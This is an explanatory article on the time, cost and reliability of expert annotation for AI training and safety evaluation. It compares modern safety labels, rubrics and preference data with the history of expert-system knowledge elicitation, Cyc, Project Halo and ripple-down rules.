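# The Cost and Reliability of Expert Annotation for AI Training and Safety Labels

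## What do experts supply to AI systems?

In annotation, people attach a judgement, correction or answer to an item so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as "the labeling or tagging of textual data with relevant information". That definition fits the older, simpler jobs, such as marking the names in a news story or sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, which almost anyone who reads the language can do. Developers turn to doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists for harder judgements, such as whether an answer about a drug dose, a contract clause or a suicidal thought is sound or merely plausible.

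Experts' contributions vary widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists four kinds of help that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners gave the company over a few months: ideal responses, analyses of the model's responses, safety ratings and general guidance. Other projects ask experts to choose between responses, write grading criteria or compose test questions. From the 1970s onwards, well before language models, specialists also supplied the facts and explicit rules that programs called expert systems applied to reach conclusions.

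### One reply, several kinds of work

A user might tell a chatbot that work is fine, but that he has worn long sleeves all summer and would rather nobody asked why. The chatbot replies that this sounds tiring, that everyone is entitled to some privacy, and that keeping a journal might help. The reply is kind but doesn't address the hint of self-harm. A psychiatrist can do several things with this exchange, which take very different amounts of time.

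If the developer wants a rating, the expert produces a safety label, which is a judgement that a prompt or response is safe, unsafe or in breach of a stated policy, sometimes on a scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health prompts. They gave each reply eight marks from 1 to 5, two for harm (severity and likelihood) and six for qualities such as empathy, correctness and clarity about what an AI cannot do. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising. After that, a rating takes roughly as long as reading the exchange and deciding, but with eight marks on 360 replies, each psychiatrist still made 2,880 decisions.

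The label depends on the categories available. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, has five headings, which *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. The reply about the journal might do reasonably well under "Supportive Conversation". But if the rater reads the sleeves as a sign of risk, the reply would get the worst mark, "High Potential for Harm", under "Confirms Risk", because the chatbot never asked about safety.

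Developers can use safety labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels on many examples. It then screens conversations that no psychiatrist has read. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe content, is one such classifier.

A preference judgement is a rater's choice of the better of two or more model responses. Suppose a second reply asks the user gently whether he has been hurting himself and whether he is safe tonight. The psychiatrist picks the second. She need not decide how bad the first one is, or where "unsafe" begins, so the choice can take little longer than reading both. With long documents the reading itself is the expense. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgements with criterion-by-criterion grading on legal work, the organisers asked annotators to spend at most 20 minutes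 on either kind of evaluation, and some of the documents ran to more than 100 pages. (The 20 minutes are an instruction and not a measured time.)

Developers use choices like the psychiatrist's to train a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the probability that reply A beats reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, and training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high wherever the experts chose A. The chatbot then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Both methods use only the psychiatrist's choice, and her reason for it, that the second reply asked and the first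 did not, goes unrecorded unless someone collects it separately.

She could also write the reply that the chatbot should have given. This takes longer than making a choice, because she must decide what to ask first and how to phrase it for someone who has just said he does not want to be asked. Developers train the model to imitate such answers. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. If so few examples can shape a model, each one has a large influence.

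### Criteria, test cases and rules

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a response. For the exchange about the sleeves, the psychiatrist might write four criteria: the reply asks directly about self-harm (weight 20), checks whether the user is safe tonight (15), points to a person or service that can help (10), and responds without blame (5). A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is typically the percentage of the total weight that the reply earns. The reply about the journal earns 5 of 50, or 10 per cent, and the reply that asks about self-harm earns 40, or 80 per cent.

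The rubrics in *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, have 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria per task, with weights from 1 to 20. Rubrics like these are more complex than a single reference answer, but they allow for good replies that differ. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online medical consultations, uses criteria specific to each case because several responses to the same patient may be clinically appropriate, and matching against one of them would penalise the rest.

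Writing criteria is slow because the expert has to anticipate replies she has not seen and say what would be wrong with them. The one large measurement here comes from a related task, grading AI-written clinical notes. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. *ProfBench* (2025) involved larger tasks, and its professionals spent around 10 to 20 hours on each one, including the time to invent the problem, write some 15 to 60 criteria and judge responses against them.

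Experts now often edit a list of criteria that a language model drafted. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians did more than approve the draft. They kept only 531 of its 4,613 criteria word for word and added 1,731 of their own. The additions are stronger evidence of their contribution than the rewording, because a reworded criterion may still set the same standard.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) passes each conversation to an AI judge, a language model that grades or labels responses in place of a person. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. Under each heading, it starts with the most serious failing, and the first "yes" sets the rating for that heading. A conversation earns "Best Practice" only if the judge gets through every question without finding a fault. Clinicians who used the questions also rated more consistently with one another than before.

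Experts also write test items, including questions and scenarios. For *ExpertQA* (2023), people with training in a field wrote questions from it and then assessed answers, averaging 13.83 minutes per question and answer. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians filled in a form for each imagined teenager, covering the teenager's history, the people around them, an opening message, facts that might come out later, and what a safe reply should contain. A second clinician then checked that the age, wording and level of risk seemed realistic. The 22 safety criteria took 11 rounds of review.

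That is a lot of labour, but each scenario can be reused many times. The researchers made 983 variants from 106 such scenarios and ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. A rating of one reply applies to other replies only through a model trained on it. The minutes spent per item are therefore a poor guide to which kind of expert work is better value for money.

Finally, the psychiatrist can be asked for a general rule. She might suggest "If the user mentions hiding his skin, and nobody has asked about self-harm, then ask." But people also cover their arms because of eczema, religious custom or a cold office, so she adds exceptions, and the exceptions need exceptions. Unlike a rating, which judges only the case in front of her, a rule has to hold for conversations that nobody has had yet. An expert system consists of a knowledge base, which stores such rules and facts, and an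 inference engine, which is the program that applies them. Getting the rules out of the specialists proved to be the main obstacle to building one.

AI developers still use written rules. OpenAI keeps detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should and should not respond to them. Mental health professionals also helped OpenAI decide when ChatGPT should create a "safety summary" and how long earlier context should count. A model learns from these policies, and they can be vague where an expert system needed a definite condition.

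### Knowledge that experts state and judgement that they exercise

If asked why the message worried her, the psychiatrist will probably mention the sleeves. They did worry her, but she may also have reacted, without noticing, to the unprompted assurance that work is fine or to the time the message was sent. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, borrow a phrase from the expert-system literature to describe this part of expertise as what the expert "does not know he knows". Rules and rubrics contain only what she can put into words, while ratings, preference judgements and worked answers also draw on expertise she can use but not describe.

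Díaz and Smith doubt that labels solve the problem that made expert systems fail. In their view, the unspoken part of expertise is lost most obviously when developers involve experts only as labellers. A label captures some of this expertise because it records the outcome of a judgement. However, it does not record the reasons for that judgement, and a model trained on the outcome may rely on something else, such as the mere presence of a helpline number.

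Experts may not judge criteria separately even when a form gives each one its own box. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists' marks for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and inferred that the psychiatrists worked from one overall sense of risk. The correlation may also have arisen because the replies that could do grave harm were mostly the ones likely to do it. For boundaries, however, one psychiatrist in the study described a specific rule in a later interview: a reply scored high only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether an expert applied a rule of that sort or relied on a trained impression.

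### Cheap, repeatable and correct

A label is quick if it takes little expert time, repeatable if other people would give the same one, and correct if it is true of the item. A label can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer counts every reply with a crisis line number as safe. The label takes almost no expert time and any two people will agree on it, but it approves a reply so cold that the user closes the chat, which one of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues regarded as a real failure. An experienced clinician may be right about the sleeves when two colleagues see nothing there, and then her label is correct but not repeatable.

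Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct for training or scoring, whether somebody verified it or a group only agreed on it. *K-Bench* (2026), a test on high-risk mental health conversations, started with the clinicians' most common answer to each item. The principal investigator and a research associate then reviewed the results against the transcript and the rubric, with ties and conflicting ratings marked for a decision. This is a careful way to find out what the rubric implies, but it doesn't test whether the rubric is right about what helps a person in crisis.

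*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely but share the same bias. The six clinicians who rated conversations for Bentley and colleagues all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and had trained on its rubric. Their agreement is good evidence that trained people can apply the rubric consistently, but much weaker evidence that clinicians elsewhere would give the same ratings.

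Some labels can be checked against a fact, such as a laboratory result. In the sleeves example, the relevant fact is what the user did in the following days or months, which no rater sees. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that "there's no blood test for a good response", and the study's three raters agreed poorly. The ground truth for such items is an informed opinion or a combination of several.

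### Who counts as an expert

Developers of the best-known chatbots now employ psychologists and psychiatrists as "safety experts", according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). But "expert" has no fixed meaning in data collection. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" in the title, and 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

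Projects that state their criteria for experts set very different standards. Mock and colleagues required a clinical licence and experience of treating adolescents. They received over 100 applications, interviewed 19 people and hired seven after a paid work trial, and five more clinicians came through earlier research collaborations. *ExpertQA* required formal education in a field and three years' work in it, and recruited its 484 participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, at $15 an hour. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) used copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of professional experience, which is surely the right expertise for judging prose. The six "domain experts" in *ARISE-RL* (2026), three of them in travel planning, were in-house colleagues who took part without outside pay.

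Reporting on annotators' expertise and training is patchy. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers of 2018 to 2025. The papers gave some indication of annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks, but mentioned training for the task in only 18.7 per cent. The expertise figure should be treated with some caution, because expertise was among the categories on which the study's human coders agreed less well when they read the same papers. In any case, a psychiatrist's licence is evidence that she can treat patients, but it does not show how well she rates a chatbot's reply from the text alone.

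## What did it cost to extract knowledge for expert systems?

An expert system needed hundreds or thousands of rules like the psychiatrist's one about covered arms, and each had to come from a specialist. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system* (Hoffman, 1984) summarises Feigenbaum's view that a program's performance depends mainly on the size and quality of its knowledge base. In his view, that knowledge consists of facts that specialists share and anyone can look up, and heuristics, the rules of plausible reasoning and good guessing that experts seldom discuss. Programmers could reuse an inference engine for another subject, but the heuristics had to come from people who had rarely put them into words.

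MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, used rules like this one: if a culture comes from the blood, nobody is certain which organism it contains, the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory dye does not stay in it) and rod-shaped, and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence that the organism is pseudomonas. For this rule, the expert had to supply five conditions and judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

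Richard Duda and John Gaschnig, quoted by Hoffman, wrote in 1981 that a few hundred rules might take several months of the expert's time and even more of the system builder's. If that means 300 rules in four months of full-time work, each rule took about two hours of the expert's time. Those numbers are guesses at what "a few hundred" and "several" mean, but any reasonable guess gives more than a minute or two per rule.

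Some builders found the work easier. Drawing on the experience of one company, Expertech, D'Agapeyeff suggested in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that getting knowledge from experts may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A firm that builds expert systems has a commercial reason to be hopeful, but the costs other builders reported do vary enormously.

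### Inside an elicitation session

Knowledge elicitation means getting an expert to express what they know in a form that others can record and use. A knowledge engineer asks the questions and turns the answers into rules. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides the techniques into three groups: analysis of experts' usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

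Hoffman tried several of these methods in 1983 with people who interpret aerial photographs for the US Army. The interpreters view overlapping pairs of photographs in stereo to identify the rock, soil and water in an area and what people have done with the land. A lot of this skill is perceptual. One expert looked at a photograph and said that anyone sent to the area would be likely to catch certain bacterial infections. The climate and the pattern of ponds and vegetation had suggested the bacteria to him.

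In an unstructured interview, a knowledge engineer might ask such an interpreter how he tells what kind of land he is looking at, then follow up on whatever sounds promising. This is a good way to learn the vocabulary, but the interpreter largely decides what comes up, and an engineer new to the field can't tell what the interpreter has left out.

Before a structured interview, the engineer prepares a list of topics or statements. Hoffman compiled 1,427 entries from textbooks and published identification guides, such as the claim that steep gully slopes imply cohesive soils. The expert read each entry aloud, accepted, corrected or deleted it, and added any he thought were missing. For example, the list said that alluvial fans (the fan-shaped deposits that streams leave) had no distinct gully shape, but the expert said they usually have U-shaped gullies.

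The engineer could instead give the interpreter a photograph and ask him to think aloud while he works on it. She then does a protocol analysis, in which she transcribes the recording, breaks it into short statements and sorts them by type. Hoffman used two types, descriptions and inferences. "Sharp ridges" is a description, and a remark that the area probably gets 10 to 15 inches of rain a year is an inference. The engineer tries to reconstruct the interpreter's reasoning from the order of the statements. For instance, an interpreter who suspects a glacial outwash plain will check whether the ground is flat or gently undulating, and will drop the idea if too many such checks fail.

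Card sorting requires less talk. The engineer writes the name of a landform on each card and asks the expert to sort the cards into piles and say what each pile has in common. Then she shuffles the cards and asks him to sort them on a different basis. If he sorts first by rock and then by drainage, she has two attributes and a value of each for every landform.

In laddering, the engineer uses set questions to move up and down a hierarchy. If she asks what kind of thing a mesa is, the interpreter answers that it is a plain. If she asks for other plains, he names buttes and terraces, and if she asks how he tells them apart, he mentions elevation. The answers fill in a diagram called a laddered grid.

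Experts do much of their ordinary work by routine, so an engineer who only watches may wait a long time to learn anything new. One remedy is to withhold information from the expert. In Hoffman's version of this task, the interpreter had one minute to study a pair of photographs, without maps or background information. The photographs were then taken away while he described the area for up to ten minutes, and returned for five minutes of discussion. Both experts were reluctant to draw conclusions from so little information, but with some encouragement they produced long chains of inference.

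The other remedy is to collect tough cases. One of Hoffman's was a small abandoned airfield on a radar image. Plants had grown through cracks in the tarmac and showed up as bright patches where a flat surface should have been dark. The interpreters identified it by comparing it with other airfields nearby, whose landing strips lay in a similar pattern because of the coastal winds. Such reasoning hardly ever appears in easy cases. The engineer can't schedule a tough case, so he or she has to wait for one or make an ordinary case harder.

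### How much came out per minute

The yield of a technique is the amount of usable knowledge it produces per unit of time. Hoffman calculated it as the number of new statements about inferences per minute of the task.

| Technique | Participants | Time counted | New statements per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | One expert | 9 of about 10 hours | 1.2 |
| Limited information | Expert 1, five photograph pairs | 15 minutes per pair | 1.9 |
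| Limited information | Expert 2, two photograph pairs | 15 minutes per pair | 2.9 |
| Tough case | Two interpreters together | 60 minutes | 1.8 |

The work behind these similar rates differed a good deal. In the structured interview, the expert changed or deleted 431 entries and added 209, for a total of 640 pieces of new information. Hoffman assumed that the expert had spent about an hour on entries he merely approved, and divided the 640 by the other nine hours. Compiling the list had taken about 60 hours before the interview. With those hours and the whole interview included, the yield falls to 0.15 a minute, or one new statement every six and a half minutes. The higher figure is still the relevant one if the expert's time is the scarce resource, because someone less specialised can read the textbooks.

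The limited information task needed little preparation but more work afterwards. Transcribing took about two minutes for each minute of tape, so a 15-minute session needed roughly another half-hour of labour before the statements could be sorted. Counting that time lowers the two experts' rates to about 0.7 and 1.0 statements a minute. Shown the same photographs of the Hudson Valley, one expert made 15 inference-related statements and the other made 61. With so few people, a talkative expert could easily make a technique look better than it is.

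The tough case yielded 1.8 statements a minute, but two specialists worked on it together, so the rate was 0.9 per minute of specialist time. Their 109 inferences included hypotheses as well as conclusions, and some of the hypotheses were wrong. The discussion also continued for days after the hour Hoffman counted, and the interpreters settled the matter only after researching the site's history.

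*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, protocol analysis, card sorts and laddered grids in two domains where the expert's job is to classify things, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four, although knowledge engineers commonly used it. With sixteen experts, it is much less likely that one person's manner of speaking produced the result.

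That is a good reason to begin with another method, but not to abandon protocol analysis. A card sort gives the engineer categories and attributes, but it doesn't record what the expert looked at first or which ideas he rejected. In Hoffman's study, only the tape-recorded discussions provided that kind of evidence. An engineer who needs to know the order of the expert's steps may have to accept a lower yield.

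Across the experiments by Hoffman and by Shadbolt and Burton, thinking aloud and unstructured interviews produced less than one informative statement per minute of total task time, while structured interviews, constrained tasks and tough cases produced between one and two. However, Hoffman's 1984 rates reach or exceed that range only when preparation and transcription are left out. His report also gave a higher rate for ordinary interviews, at one or two sentences or propositions a minute, but a sentence need not contain anything new.

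Duda and Gaschnig's estimate implies two hours of expert time for each rule. Even at two statements a minute, an expert would produce 240 statements in that time, so that rate would not explain how a few hundred rules could take months. Presumably most of the time went on other work, such as deciding which statements belonged together, putting them into a form the program could use, running it on cases, and going back to the expert when it gave a foolish answer.

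### Plausible knowledge from people who had none

Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a domain through knowledge elicitation, as if they were experts. These people built plausible knowledge bases using only common sense.

Someone who has never interpreted an aerial photograph can guess that steep hills go with hard rock and that marshy ground drains badly. Laddering and card sorting also give participants a structure to fill in, so their answers have the right form whether or not they know anything about the subject.

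The result casts doubt on every yield figure given so far, because a count of statements per minute includes any statement that looks informative. A fluent participant without expertise might score well, and knowledge engineers, who usually came from outside the field, would have had trouble noticing. To find out whether a knowledge base contains expertise, someone has to run it on cases with known answers, or at least show it to another specialist.

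Having a specialist check a list does not fully settle what belongs on it either. All 1,427 entries on Hoffman's list came from published texts and guides, yet his expert altered or deleted 30 per cent of them. Hoffman concluded that published guides should not be trusted, which he said was well known among interpreters. But he used only one expert for this part of the study. Many of the corrections reflected that expert's own experience of particular landforms, and a second interpreter might have restored some of what the first crossed out.

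### Cyc and Project Halo

Session rates cover only one stage of the work, and the cost of a finished system should include the rest. The best-known total is for Cyc, an attempt to write down a large part of human common sense by hand in a formal language. Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, put Cyc's cost at about 1,000 person-years and $120 million. Cyc had 21 million axioms, which are statements the system takes as true and reasons from, so each cost about $5.71.

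*Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of $2 to $6 per axiom for the same $120 million, which implies 20 to 60 million axioms. It cites a 2017 conference presentation by Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, for the total. The total therefore comes from the developer of a commercial product, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

Writing 21 million axioms in 1,000 person-years works out to 21,000 per person-year, or about one every six minutes in a 2,000-hour working year. A buyer couldn't use this average to predict what the next axiom would cost, because a program could add thousands of simple facts such as "Lyon is a city" in an afternoon, while people might argue for a week over one general principle about time or ownership. Cyc has plenty of the harder material, and Heist and colleagues found its logical structure the most complex of the public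 collections they compared. The average is also a poor guide to expert time, because the people who wrote Cyc were mainly specialists in representing knowledge, who did not have to interview a doctor for each entry.

Project Halo dealt more directly with specialist knowledge. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, wanted a program that could answer new scientific questions. In the pilot, three teams each had four months to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then had to answer 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations. Most of their marks for correctness were above 40 per cent, a score comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale and close to the average human candidate's.

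Vulcan and the teams estimated the cost at around $10,000 a page, which makes some $700,000 for each team. They considered this far too high for the library of science they had in mind. It was also a favourable test in several ways:

- The organisers had picked pages that required no understanding of diagrams and no reasoning under uncertainty.
- Two of the teams started with large stores of general concepts that they had built up over years, and the cost of those is not in the $10,000.
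- The programs could not read English questions. The teams had a further two weeks to translate the exam into formal language by hand.
- Nobody had to maintain the result. The systems had to get through one exam, and the teams had not finished encoding the 70 pages when the four months ran out.

Only the team led by SRI International had professional chemists helping from the start, and it scored slightly higher than the others. Its four chemists first condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of laws and terms, which the knowledge engineers worked from. The other teams relied on knowledge engineers who learned the chemistry as they went, and these teams later said they would use chemists if they did it again. Evidently the textbook, though enough for a student, left out things the programs needed.

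The cost may have fallen steeply afterwards. Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* (2008) reported that Vulcan's contractors had cut it to $100 a page, a hundredfold saving, but the figure comes from the sponsor's own project manager. Xconomy also reported that a first experiment had involved 12 students and that Vulcan planned to use 20 or 30 in the next one to get a more reliable result. The reported drop in cost came as the project moved towards doing without the knowledge engineer. *Project Halo Update* describes a later system, AURA, with which specialists in physics, chemistry and biology could write the knowledge base themselves.

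### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney had arrived at a similar idea from years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. They noticed that experts never told the team how they had reached a judgement. According to Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, the experts instead justified the judgement, and their justification changed with the context in which they gave it.

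A doctor who has diagnosed an underactive thyroid may justify the diagnosis with one test result if a colleague thinks the patient is healthy, and with a different one if the colleague suspects a drug side effect. Both justifications are sound, but if a knowledge engineer records either one as a general rule, it will fail on other patients. The engineer then has to get a new justification from the doctor for a new context, and fit it in among existing rules that may conflict with it.

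With Compton's method, called ripple-down rules, experts only have to explain why one case differs from another, which they are good at. For example, a laboratory might want to add comments to its cholesterol reports. The knowledge base starts with a single default rule that applies to every report and adds no comment. Then a report arrives with a cholesterol level of 7.3, above the laboratory's upper limit of 5.5. The pathologist writes "Raised cholesterol, consider treatment" and selects "cholesterol above 5.5" as the reason. The program stores the comment and reason as an exception to the default rule, along with the patient's report, which Compton's group calls a cornerstone case.

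The next patient with high cholesterol already takes Zocor, a drug that lowers it. The program proposes the same comment, which is wrong for this patient. The pathologist replaces it with a comment that the level is still high despite the drug and that the doctor might raise the dose. The program then lists the differences between this patient and the cornerstone case, perhaps that this patient is older, is male and takes Zocor. The pathologist picks Zocor, and the program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule about raised cholesterol.

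From then on, the program runs each report through the rules. If the report satisfies a rule, the program checks that rule's exceptions, and if it doesn't, the program tries the next alternative. The program then uses the comment from the last rule the report satisfied. The report of a patient who takes Zocor and has normal cholesterol never reaches the Zocor rule, so the pathologist didn't have to think about such patients when she wrote that rule. She also didn't have to decide where the rule should go, because the program put it where the mistake had happened.

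Reports often need several comments at once, and Kang and colleagues describe a version that allows this. A new rule may then affect several cornerstone cases, and there may be no single feature that separates the new case from all of them. Suppose the new patient has features A and B, one stored patient has only A, and another has only B. The program shows the expert how the new patient differs from each stored patient, one at a time. The expert picks B to exclude the first and then A to exclude the second, and the rule becomes "A and B". The program repeats this until the new rule no longer matches any stored case that its comment doesn't fit.

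The expert's choice of feature still matters. Kang and colleagues used programs of varying skill in place of a human expert to build knowledge bases from three datasets, one of them medical. When the program picked distinguishing features at random, the systems made more errors. With even partial guidance, their error rates were comparable to those of a machine-learning method on the same data. The experts were simulated and the comparison involved no statistical tests, but the results suggest that ripple-down rules record something the expert knows beyond the fact that two cases differ.

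### What 77 seconds paid for

PEIRS, which added comments to chemical pathology reports, was the method's first major success. It went into routine use with about 200 rules and later reached about 1,800, so the pathologists wrote almost nine-tenths of the rules after it was in use. They needed an engineer only to set up the data at the beginning.

The largest figures come from a private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia. According to the University of New South Wales lecture slides *Ripple Down Rules*, seven knowledge bases there interpreted 6,302,456 cases. Pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule. That is roughly a hundred times faster than the two hours per rule suggested by Duda and Gaschnig's estimate.

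Several things made the difference. Nobody interviewed the pathologists or analysed their field in advance. They wrote a rule only when a real report came out wrong, and they did it as part of checking reports, which was their job anyway. Each rule had to be right only in the place where the program put it. In an ordinary expert system, a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones, so maintenance gets slower as the system grows. Here the program limited the effect to cases that had reached the same point and protected the stored ones automatically. (A past case that nobody stored could still get a different comment.)

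The 353 hours cannot include reading all the reports, however, because they come to only a fifth of a second for each of the 6.3 million cases. Looking at every report for ten seconds would have taken pathologists about 17,500 hours, some fifty times as long as writing the rules. Someone had to check enough reports to find the errors, whether or not the laboratory regarded this as an extra cost. The initial work on the data is a separate cost too. It matters because the expert needs suitable features to choose from, and according to the slides, the work takes much longer and produces far more rules with the wrong ones.

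The practice's figures also come from interested parties. A company that sells the method kept the log, and the university group that invented it presented the results. The University of New South Wales reports on seven of the practice's 20 knowledge bases, and those seven may not be typical. The slides give the error rate as 0.2 per cent, with 1.3 per cent in brackets and a question mark after the word "error". This is too vague to show how often a comment was medically wrong, as opposed to how often a pathologist changed it.

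### Statements, axioms and rules

The figures of a minute per statement, six minutes per axiom and 77 seconds per rule aren't directly comparable, because the units differ in content and scope. A statement in one of Hoffman's transcripts might be a guess about a single airfield, of no use anywhere else. A MYCIN rule combines five conditions with a strength of evidence and is meant to hold for any patient who meets them. A ripple-down rule may contain just one condition, such as "takes Zocor", and means very little without the rules above it.

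Axioms vary just as much. The Halo team from the German company Ontoprise answered the chemistry questions with 345 axioms, plus hundreds of concepts and individual facts. If the team had spent all of its $700,000 on the axioms, each would have cost about $2,000, or some 350 times as much as an axiom in Cyc. Cycorp, which develops Cyc, also took part in the Halo pilot. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the other teams', but it scored slightly lower on the exam.

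At an assumed $200 an hour, the 77 seconds a pathologist spent on each rule cost about $4.30, roughly the same as an axiom in Cyc. Yet the whole set of 16,558 rules would have cost only about $71,000 in expert time, and the laboratories used it on millions of reports. Ripple-down rules were cheap chiefly because the pathologists needed so few of them, about one for every 380 cases, and could write them without a knowledge engineer.

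## How much expert time and money does a usable item take today?

The 77 seconds that pathologists spent on each ripple-down rule did not include the reading that led them to write it. The price of an annotated item today can also leave out some of the work. A developer who knows only what question writers were paid still has to add the pay of the people who checked the questions, the cost of training everyone, and the money spent on discarded questions.

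The full cost per usable item includes all of this. It is the total spent on writing, checking and rejected work, divided by the number of items kept. Where all the items are of one kind, the formula is:

full cost per usable item = (author's wage × writing time + number of checkers × checkers' wage × checking time + overhead) ÷ share of items kept

Overhead is each draft's portion of everything else, such as recruitment, training, management and the fee of any agency or platform.

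Suppose a doctor who earns $100 an hour takes 60 minutes to write a question about drug doses, and two more doctors at the same rate each spend 20 minutes checking it. The writing costs $100 and the checking $67, so 100 drafts cost $16,667, excluding overhead. If the developer keeps 60 of them, each usable question costs about $278, nearly three times the cost of writing one draft.

The developer spent $111 of that $278 on drafts it threw away. Keeping 80 per cent of the drafts would cut the cost to $208. Dropping the second checker would instead cut it to $222, provided the remaining checker rejected the same drafts. If the first checker caught every bad draft and the second read only the 60 that passed, the cost would be $256, and both checkers would still read every question that was kept.

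The formula treats every draft as either kept or rejected. In practice, experts repair many drafts, and the repair time should be counted along with the writing and checking time. A developer also needs a rule for deciding which items to keep, and the choice can greatly change the result.

### Which labels are usable?

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to label whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, to nobody in particular ("if a customer rings, tell them I'm out") or to one specific person ("my dentist said they were moving"). Some comments made sense only in the context of the surrounding discussion.

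Forty-one of the annotators were crowdworkers from the site Prolific who had listed "English language" among their skills. They earned £15 an hour, and each labelled 48 comments in about an hour, which came to $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann later discarded the work of 23 of them but had paid all 41, so the cost rose to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the crowdworkers cost before the discards but less than they cost afterwards.

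However, not all the discarded crowdworkers had done careless work. Hartmann pooled the crowdworkers and students, removed anyone who scored below chance on the comments that needed context, and then kept the more accurate half of the rest. That left 20 people, so about 40 of the 48 must have passed the first test and only about eight failed it. If all eight were crowdworkers and Hartmann had dropped nobody else, the crowd's labels would have cost about $51 per 100.

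The same procedure kept only two of the seven students. Dividing the students' pay among the labels of those two gives about $241 per 100. The students are therefore cheaper only if all their labels count as usable while most of the crowdworkers' labels do not. The students were right 80.8 per cent of the time and the crowdworkers 68.5 per cent, which is some reason to treat the groups differently, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

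Hartmann also calculated the cost per 100 correct labels, which was lower for the crowd ($59.82) than for the students ($85.13). The crowd figure includes every crowdworker's labels, and the correct ones could be counted because Hartmann already had an answer for each comment. Someone buying labels for new material has no such answers, so they can't separate the correct labels from the wrong ones. Even if the buyer could pick out the better annotators, as Hartmann did, only about 78.5 per cent of the remaining labels would be correct, at a cost of roughly $119 per 100 correct labels.

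Some of the "wrong" labels were useful. Annotators were instructed to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many chose the generic category, which fitted the definition they had just read. Their answers and comments revealed this inconsistency in the scheme, and Hartmann revised it. Accepting the generic label on the three comments concerned raised the retained group's accuracy only slightly, from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent, but a developer who simply filters out low-scoring annotators loses this kind of information after having paid for it.

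### Items that experts build and test

Some of the most detailed accounts of effort come from teams that built tests for language models. *ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models translate data-analysis code from one software library to another. It has 1,600 small tasks, each with a short piece of code, and 200 larger ones that involve a complete project. Six annotators, each with 5 to 10 years of professional experience in data science, built the tasks, and three senior experts oversaw the checks.

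A small task took an annotator about 20 minutes to create. The annotator took code from a public source and changed it so that a model could not just recall the original, for example by making it calculate the total instead of the highest value. The annotator then rewrote the code for the second library and wrote tests to show that both versions did the same thing.

A second annotator, who had not helped build the task, spent another 15 minutes looking for flaws in it. This annotator put deliberate mistakes into the code to check that the tests caught them, and tried valid alternative solutions to check that the tests accepted them. The two annotators agreed on 93.2 per cent of the small tasks and 89.7 per cent of the projects before the senior experts settled their differences.

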